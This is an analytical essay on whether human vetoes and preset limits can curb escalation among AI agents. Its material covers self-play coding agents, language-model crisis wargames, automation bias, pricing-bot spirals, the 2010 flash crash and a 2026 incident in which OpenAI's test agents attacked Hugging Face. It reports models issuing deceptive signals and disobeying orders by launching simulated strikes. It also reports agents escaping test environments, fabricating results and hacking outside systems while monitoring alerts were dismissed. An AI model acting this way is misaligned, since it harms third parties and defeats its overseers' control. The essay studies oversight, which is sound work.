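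The people best placed to moderate a race between two agents would be in much the same position as those watching pairs. They could ask for a change, but would have to judge its effect from outside. The experiment measured whether people enjoyed the game and felt they had influenced it, but not whether the contest became milder. It showed that people can change the rules between games by talking, within limits that someone else has set. Those limits are the more dependable safeguard, because they hold whatever the players request and however the language model interprets it.

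### When one learner sets the problems

In an arms race, one learner can also set problems for another to solve. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a single language model in both roles. The model first put bugs into real software and weakened the tests that would have caught them. It then tried to repair the software, using a description of the tests its solution had to pass.

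The setter lost points for bugs that the solver always or never repaired, and otherwise earned more for harder bugs. Its reward was 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded, unless all of them failed or all succeeded, when it was −0.8. With eight attempts per bug, the setter does best when the solver's success rate is roughly a fifth to a quarter. If the rate is much lower, all eight attempts are likely to fail and the setter loses points.

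Wei and colleagues argue that a clever enough setter could reach this target without teaching the solver anything. It could write software that fails at random most of the time, then scramble the code so thoroughly that nobody could find the cause. A setter with fewer options could still settle on one narrow kind of task, such as multiplying ever longer numbers. Whenever the solver improved, the setter would add digits until the success rate fell back to the target, and the solver would learn very little that was useful elsewhere.

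This drift is a theoretical prediction about a capable setter with enough training, but their system showed a milder version without reaching that point. When the instructions only asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes. Instructions to remove substantial pieces of code, or to undo past improvements, produced more useful problems.

The proposed remedies are to base problems on a wide variety of real software, keep the setter close to its original instructions, and stop self-play before the empty strategy emerges. Using real software constrains the subject matter of the tasks, limiting both their range and their strangeness. Their difficulty can still rise, as a designer would want in a useful race.

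### When human input is unnecessary or wrong

The same experiment is also evidence against relying too heavily on people. The self-play model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two tests of software repair, and it did better throughout training than a model that learned from problem descriptions and tests written or selected by people. Its designers still chose the software and wrote the instructions, but people did not have to write the individual problems.

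DORA and the second Generals.io agent also became stronger than top players without human games. AlphaStar collapsed without human data, but that result applies less widely than it seems to, because training was limited and useful strategies in StarCraft II are very hard to find by chance. OpenAI Five became superhuman at Dota without human demonstrations, though people had designed its rewards in detail. In contests between two opposed sides, human input mainly speeds up learning. In seven-player Diplomacy, however, success depends on other people's conventions, and self-play had no way to learn what those were.

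Records of human games also include the players' mistakes. Straka and Schmid trained an agent to imitate human players, and it could beat mediocre players, but it played in a narrow way that others could easily exploit. They used only 16,320 of their 347,000 recorded games, after removing unusually long games, games from older versions and games without a highly rated player. This selection produced better agents than a larger one with weaker players. Anchoring the agent to the full set would have pulled it towards habits that good players avoid.

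Adding more teachers does not necessarily correct such errors. In an early experiment, described in *Examples as Interaction* (Kalles and Fykouras, 2009), 20 pupils and 12 teachers each played 40 games against a program that learned from them. Some of this individual teaching improved the program's play, but simple attempts to combine what the separate copies had learned diluted the improvement. A designer who anchors an agent to the average of many people may likewise get a policy that none of them would recommend.

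## Crisis games with people and with language models

Researchers use wargames to study hostile escalation, the growth in severity within a single crisis. Players act as governments or commanders and choose from a list of actions. In recent years, some of the players have been language models.

The language models in these games have fixed weights and adapt only by reading what has happened so far in the game. No one trained them against each other, so this is weak evidence about how co-training affects hostility. The studies are more useful for judging whether people show more restraint than the systems that might advise or replace them.

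### Eight nations run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations, all controlled by the same language model. Each game lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate language model then described the consequences. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack, and a neutral one with no hostile event. The nations had reasons to clash even in the neutral scenario, because some wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it.

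The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear action. A nation's score for a turn was the sum of the scores for its actions. They ran ten games with each of five models in each scenario. The table shows the results for the neutral scenario.

| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Average score |
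|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly by the end in any scenario. Escalation scores also jumped without warning, in some games by more than 50% in a single turn. GPT-3.5 had the largest average rise, from 10.15 to 26.02. Rivera and colleagues call this a 256% increase, but it is a 156% increase, because the final score was 2.56 times the initial one.

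The scoring can show escalation even when a nation's hostile actions do not outnumber its peaceful ones. One peaceful gesture and one show of force, for example, give a score of +2. The total also combines how often a model acts with how severe its actions are. Fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear action, which is why GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4-Base despite taking about one nuclear action per game, compared with 20 for GPT-4-Base.

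GPT-4-Base is a base model. GPT-4 had further training, including training to avoid harm, and took no nuclear actions in any scenario. This suggests that designers can moderate hostile escalation a great deal before a game begins, but the comparison is imperfect because GPT-4-Base also received a shorter prompt without the history of past actions.

These models are now several generations old, and no people played the game. Rivera and colleagues point out that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but those were separate games, so the difference could come from the rules as easily as from the players.

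### Experts and models in the same crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) directly compared people with language models in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis in which a US carrier group faces a large number of Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Each team advised the president, whose priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

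In the first move, the team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, it learned that the president had used the weapon, which had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The team then had to respond to China, which was either escalating or trying to preserve the status quo. Three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulated teams of six players in the same situation. People and models never played each other, and choices in the first move did not affect the second.

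The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, in the sense that the researchers found no significant difference. (With only 48 human teams, they could have missed some real ones.) On the remaining actions, the models differed from people in both directions:

- In the first move, all three models more often said to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon, but only for automated targeting.
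- In the second move, all three more often increased defence production at home. GPT-3.5 also favoured calling up reserves, GPT-4 domestic intelligence work, and GPT-4o clandestine operations.

Later summaries sometimes simplify these results. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, says the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but Lamparth and colleagues say only that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive, and their results depend on the set-up. They measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than people when they stated a team's decision directly, and came closer to the human level when they first wrote out a discussion between the players. GPT-4o became more aggressive than people as the discussion grew longer.

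The experts also escalated in most games. Of the expert teams that were aggressive in the first move, 94% were aggressive again in the second. Of those that began with de-escalation, 65% turned aggressive in the second move, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. People may have been somewhat more likely to stay restrained, but the uncertainty ranges for people and GPT-4 overlap widely.

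The teams differed more clearly in how they argued. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Describing all of them as strict pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their decisions. On a human team, a pacifist would presumably object to a strike. If disagreement helps restrain a government, a model that simulates the whole team removes that restraint.

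Presidential instructions also did not reliably restrain the models. When the researchers added the president's three priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it chose to hold fire less often. The models may have given more weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list.

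### A nuclear tournament

Payne used much newer models and let them play against each other for longer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then chose a public *signal*, which announced an intended action, and a private *action*, which could differ from it. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender at −95, through a return to the starting position at 0, to all-out nuclear war at 1,000. Nuclear signalling began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic attack at 850. The models received descriptions of the steps but not the numbers.

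The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, to represent a technical failure or a disobeyed order. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games, and some models then planned to exploit the accident, for example by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight steps below zero, which ran from a minimal concession to surrender. When models de-escalated, they chose less violence but conceded nothing. Nuclear threats did little to make opponents back down, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

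The signals were informative, but opponents did not always use them well. Claude's mild actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but its actions in the middle range were more severe than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adjust. Players therefore didn't reliably develop a counter-strategy from the history of play, which is one way these games differ from an arms race between agents that train.

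Time limits strongly affected who won. Twelve games had an explicit deadline, and nine had none but stopped after 40 turns. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost, and the median of the highest step it reached was 175. With a deadline, the median was 900, and GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game. Against Claude, it lost three games without a deadline and won three with one.

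GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games, all of them games with deadlines. If the wins had been spread at random, this would happen about 3% of the time, so the reversal is unlikely to be pure luck. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a struggle for a regime's survival. He did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, so the threat of losing everything may have mattered as much as the deadline.

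### What a veto would have had to stop

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. It had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one case and tactical strikes on military targets (725), which it described as strictly limited, in the other.

An official who approved each order would have seen only the lesser action, because the accidents happened afterwards. The official could have prevented those two wars only by refusing the lesser order because of what might go wrong, or by stopping its execution.

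The 725 case also shows how easily a warning can be lost. On the final turn, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, so the signal was honest, and the accident caused the rest of the escalation. Payne presents the attack as the end of a deception because GPT-5.2 had spent many turns signalling stronger action than it took. Gemini had learned to discount such signals and predicted a conventional attack. A human supervisor who had watched 18 turns of empty threats might have made the same mistake.

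Restraint by only one side was a disadvantage in this game. GPT-5.2's opponents learned that they could safely put pressure on it, and it lost all four games it played against other models without a deadline. When it played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. A person who vetoes escalation by one side may therefore encourage the other side to escalate, unless that side is under similar control.

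### How far the tournament generalises

Payne's game gave the models strong reasons to fight. Every game had a winner, even after nuclear strikes, and some prompts told a leader that the opportunity might not come again or that backing down would lose allies. One of the two leaders' roles was also written to favor risk. No people played under these rules, so it is unknown whether people would have made concessions. Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that held leaders back during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He also considers that people may be less restrained than they seem, because the historical record contains only crises that happened to end without nuclear use.

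All three companies have released newer models since, and nobody seems to have published a replication. The closest comparison is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. The model advised a real state and chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and the wording, and asked each question five times.

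Every model in the benchmark recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. In the tournament, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every deadline game, but that figure counts whole games, while the benchmark figures count single answers. Deadline games lasted 11 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 20% of games of that length. Counting by game therefore accounts for some of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the situation, because a model in the benchmark answers one question and has no opponent who has been escalating for ten turns.

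Wording that added pressure had a smaller effect in the benchmark than deadlines seemed to have in the tournament. Sentences stating that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear answers by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 8.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest rise. Which state the models advised mattered more. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and in about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the variation between states may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

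The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that the same model might give a much milder answer if asked again. Asking several times would easily reveal this, but consistent advice is not necessarily mild. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, and it recommended nuclear use more often than any other, in 1.9% of answers.

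Fixed menus of answers can also hide a willingness to bargain. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions about arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation on certain conditions. Players in crisis games might be less stubborn if they could trade concessions.

### People alongside autonomous weapons

A different kind of wargame keeps people in charge but gives them weapons that can act on their own. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes one such game about a conventional conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals each side sends in a crisis, particularly signals that it wants to de-escalate.

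The players could set how much autonomy their systems had, and they used the settings to show resolve. By giving a machine more freedom to fire, a player warns the enemy that an attack may bring a response no one can stop. People in this game sometimes weakened their own control on purpose, because control made their threats less convincing. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz with a similar result, that automated nuclear threats are more credible because they leave people less room to back out. A rule that requires human approval has to overcome this incentive to give up control.

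This game was exploratory, and the evidence that speed caused the escalation comes from what happened during play. RAND does not report a matching game with slower systems. The game is good evidence that inadvertent escalation can happen with people present, but not of how often it would happen.

RAND's tactical games did compare play with and without AI. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game about a battle between small American and Russian forces. Participants played a baseline game and then one with AI-enabled vehicles, some remotely operated and others fully autonomous. The rules allowed countermeasures such as jamming.

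The remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that were easier for the enemy to exploit than those of autonomous or crewed vehicles. Players often used robotic vehicles as bait, presumably because losing one kills no one. These games began after fighting had broken out and tested how well the vehicles performed, so they provide no direct evidence about escalation. They do show why a commander might want to remove a distant human operator. If the operator can control a vehicle only by radio, an enemy who jams the link also prevents the operator from vetoing the vehicle's actions.

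### When a person only approves

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise means less if the person routinely accepts the machine's recommendations. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

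Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

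In the easier rounds, where participants had enough information to check the answer, members of the public abandoned a correct answer on wrong AI advice in 9% of all trials. Some of those trials had correct advice, so the rate when the advice was wrong was higher. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They were also more discerning, switching in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had reportedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

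Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement but say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the public had good reason to take advice. They averaged only 52% correct in the practice round, which is close to guessing, while the cadets averaged 77%.

The experiment also made independent judgement easier than it would be in a crisis, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An official with a veto usually sees the machine's proposal first. This difference suggests that having the official record a view before reading the recommendation would be a practical safeguard.

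More distrust of machines would not always help, because people sometimes override a machine that is right. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Distrust did help in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts how the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

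Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that Petrov was also disobeying procedure, and they ask whether a military AI system would leave room for such disobedience. They also describe 2025 experiments by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 language models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. An instruction not to fire is therefore weaker than a real veto, where the weapon can't fire unless a person acts.

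### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies isolates the effect of human judgement. To do that, researchers would have to run the same crisis game with and without a person who can veto serious actions. No such experiment seems to have been published. The nearest designs each lack part of this comparison. Lamparth and colleagues replaced the people entirely, and Kahn and colleagues tested approval without a crisis. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), a human commander receives suggestions from two AI advisers and has 30 seconds for each decision, but the study focuses on whom the commander trusts and blames.

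Payne's game could be adapted to test whether a person can moderate the models. In one condition, the models would play unattended. In another, a person would see each action above a chosen level of escalation before it took effect and could block it. The same accidents would have to occur in both conditions. In a third, the same number of actions would be blocked at random, because blocking or delay might make a game milder even if the person chose no better than chance. The veto should also be tested on one side and on both sides, because one-sided restraint did so badly in the tournament.

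*The Prompt War* (2025) argues that games mixing people and AI cannot be run often enough to show systematically what drives the AI's decisions. That is a problem for a study with many variables, but testing a veto is simpler. If half of the games run without people ended in nuclear use, and a veto cut that share to a quarter, about 60 games in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the games with a veto need people, and one per game would be enough, so the test would require about 60 people. Lamparth and colleagues recruited more than three times that many experts.

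The results would have to include the vetoes that did harm. A person who blocked every action would prevent nuclear war in the simulation but might lose every game, and no government would run its defences that way. Participants would also know that nobody could die, so they might approve a strike they would refuse in a real crisis, or refuse one they would approve if their own country were under attack.

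## What deployed systems show about stopping in time

No crisis game has yet tested whether a person with a veto can stop an escalation in time. Accidents with deployed systems provide some evidence, because they involved real delays. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of one book into the millions. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company over three days. None of these was an arms race between learners, but we can compare how fast the trouble grew with how fast people noticed and acted.

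### A book for $23.7 million

*The Making of a Fly*, a classic book on fruit fly biology, is out of print. When a member of Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley looked for it on Amazon, used copies started at $35.54 and the cheaper of two new copies was $1,730,045.91. Eisen checked the page repeatedly and worked out the cause, which he explains in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) also reports these factors.

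Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

This is growth of 27% a day, which doubles a price about every three days. When the laboratory first saw the listing, bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times profnath's, or about $2.2 million. It peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, which is 10.78 times as much. The number of rounds in between was

ln 10.78 / ln 1.2684 ≈ 10.0

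The result is almost exactly a whole number, which is good evidence that the reported factors are right and that both programs applied them without interruption.

The starting price is unknown. If bordeebook had begun at $134.97, its price just after the spiral ended, it would have needed about 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to reach the peak.

Neither program learned anything, and each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath apparently wanted to have the lowest price by a tiny margin. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a markup. But because profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, any markup above 0.17% would make both prices rise indefinitely.

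On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Eisen concludes that somebody had finally noticed. Bordeebook's price was still 1.270589 times profnath's, so bordeebook's program had not changed. If profnath had returned to its old rule, the spiral would have started again.

The programs moved slowly enough for a person to step in. Ten rounds took ten days and raised the price roughly tenfold, so a seller who checked the listing once a week would have caught the error long before the price reached a million dollars. A price ceiling would have worked even if nobody checked. Starting at $134.97, bordeebook's price would have hit a $1,000 limit in the ninth round.

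### Thirteen minutes and five seconds

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account of the 2010 crash, written by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American agencies that regulate futures and shares. The crash lasted minutes, and the report came out nearly five months later.

The trouble began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., one firm started to sell 75,000 contracts to protect itself against a fall in the market. Its program was set to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

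High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the selling for about nine minutes. Over the next three minutes they sold heavily, which raised the trading volume and made the firm's program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program with this rule sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has arrived.

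For another minute and a half, the high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves because too few others wanted to buy. By 2:45, the firm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official figures for all "fundamental" traders, those who wanted to change what they held and not just trade in and out. The sellers among them had sold over 80,000 contracts net since 2:32, while the buyers had bought only about 50,000. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, the index fell about 3% in four minutes.

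At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further price falls. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, then began to recover.

The original seller's program kept selling into the rising market after the pause, until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. It had 40,000 contracts left at 2:45, so it must have sold faster during the recovery than during the fall. The selling program alone therefore can't explain the crash. The willingness of others to buy changed around the time of the pause.

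The rebound began at the same moment as the pause, so it is plausible that the pause alone caused it. But prices had already fallen a long way, and bargain hunters might have arrived anyway.

The safeguard also covered only one market. From about 2:45, a second shortage of buyers hit individual shares, which had no such pause. Some trades went through at absurd prices, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. The SEC and the exchanges then agreed on a six-month trial of a similar rule for individual shares. If an S&P 500 share rose or fell by 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes.

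The selling program followed a fixed rule, so it did not learn. Some high-frequency firms may have used programs that adjusted themselves to recent data, but the official account of events does not depend on this.

### Dates of the July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their cybersecurity abilities. The incident is evidence about how long detection takes. It was not an arms race between learners, because OpenAI had already trained the models and Hugging Face's defences were not being trained against them. The agents did, however, adapt to what they found.

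The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party | 5 |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert prompts an investigation at OpenAI | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly | 10 |
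| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 14 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | 38 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run it had held back for longer | 48 |

Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection to the week of 16 July, after the intrusion had spread over a weekend. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI used details from Hugging Face's investigation to help link the attack to its own agents. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to make that link.

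No one at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was under way, because no one there knew about it. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report confirms that the attack began on 11 July and adds that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI's own investigation was outside METR's remit, so the dates on which OpenAI noticed and understood the attack come only from OpenAI.

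The training pause came too late to affect the attack and was meant to prevent another. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously capable at hacking as reasons for the pause. Its length is therefore a poor measure of how strongly OpenAI responded to the attack.

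### Limits set beforehand and judgements made in the moment

The machines' speed made it harder for people to stop them in RAND's wargame with autonomous weapons and in the 2010 crash, when the steepest part of the fall took about four minutes. But the booksellers had weeks, and OpenAI had three days during the attack itself. In those two cases, the people who could have stopped the process did not know there was anything to stop.

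Sometimes people saw a warning and misjudged it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about an earlier run of the same evaluation. Staff on call investigated and could have ended the run, but they advised that there was no need to. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the missed warnings as a central finding.

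The futures exchange avoided this difficulty by deciding in advance what to do. Its pause took effect without anyone having to notice the fall, agree on its cause or take responsibility for halting the market. A price ceiling would have worked the same way for the booksellers. Such limits are still a form of human moderation because people choose them, but they do so before the emergency, when they have time to think and to test the rule on past data.

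Such a limit works only if somebody foresees what to measure. A price limit is easy to define because everyone can agree on what a 10% move in five minutes means. It is much harder to write a rule that detects when an agent has begun to do something its developers never intended. Even a good rule has no effect where it is not installed, as the collapse in individual share prices showed. A rule that is too strict will also interrupt harmless activity, and people may then loosen it or switch it off.

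A person deciding in the moment can deal with things no one foresaw. An on-call engineer can ask what an odd signal means, which a fixed threshold can't do. But the engineer has to be awake, understand the signal and be willing to accept the consequences of a false alarm. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which gets a decision sooner but doesn't improve the responder's judgement.

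An automatic limit can also give people time to make a decision. Five seconds is enough for a trader who is already watching to place an order, but not for a group to discuss what is happening. The halt for single shares lasts five minutes. The CFTC and SEC concluded that a pause can give traders time to rethink and algorithms time to reset.

For AI agents, the equivalent would be to suspend a run automatically after a serious alert and require a person's approval to restart it. On 27 June, the run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. If an alert had suspended it automatically, the same uncertainty would have favoured leaving it stopped. The staff might still have approved a restart, and frequent false alarms would make approval routine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that operate at the speed of the agents, which suggests automatic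 limits, at least for the initial response.

How quickly people must act also depends on whether they can undo the damage. The booksellers could correct an absurd price at any time before a sale, and exchanges could cancel trades days after the crash. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords and rebuild its machines, but it could not undo the exposure of private data. In a war, almost nothing is reversible after the first strike, so a delay that was only embarrassing in the book market would be disastrous. People's success at correcting reversible mistakes is therefore weak evidence that they could stop escalation between states.

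### How far three cases can be trusted

With only three cases, almost any pattern could be a coincidence. The cases also differ in so many ways that the type of control can't explain the results by itself. The crash had an automatic pause and ended quickly, but thousands of people in the market also had a financial reason to buy when prices were too low. Nobody had a similar reason to interrupt OpenAI's evaluation.

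None of the cases has a comparison group either. Measuring the effect of the pause would require similar crashes without one. The rule for single shares allows a better test, because researchers can compare shares that fell just over 10% in five minutes with shares that fell just under 10%. The two groups should be similar except that trading stopped in only one of them. AI developers could run a similar comparison by recording every alert, whether or not anyone acted on it, and what happened next.

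Outsiders currently see mainly the failures that became public. Eisen would not have written about the price spiral if a seller had spotted it at $300. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from a test environment, fabricated results or did something their users had not wanted. These cases show that the July attack was not a unique lapse, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how often staff stopped an agent early.

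The same gap makes it hard to judge the decision of 27 June. Letting the run continue may have been a reasonable mistake if OpenAI's staff had seen hundreds of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, but it was a much worse one if such alerts were rare. Missing cases can also bias the picture in the other direction, since attacks that nobody detects have the longest detection times but never appear in the record.
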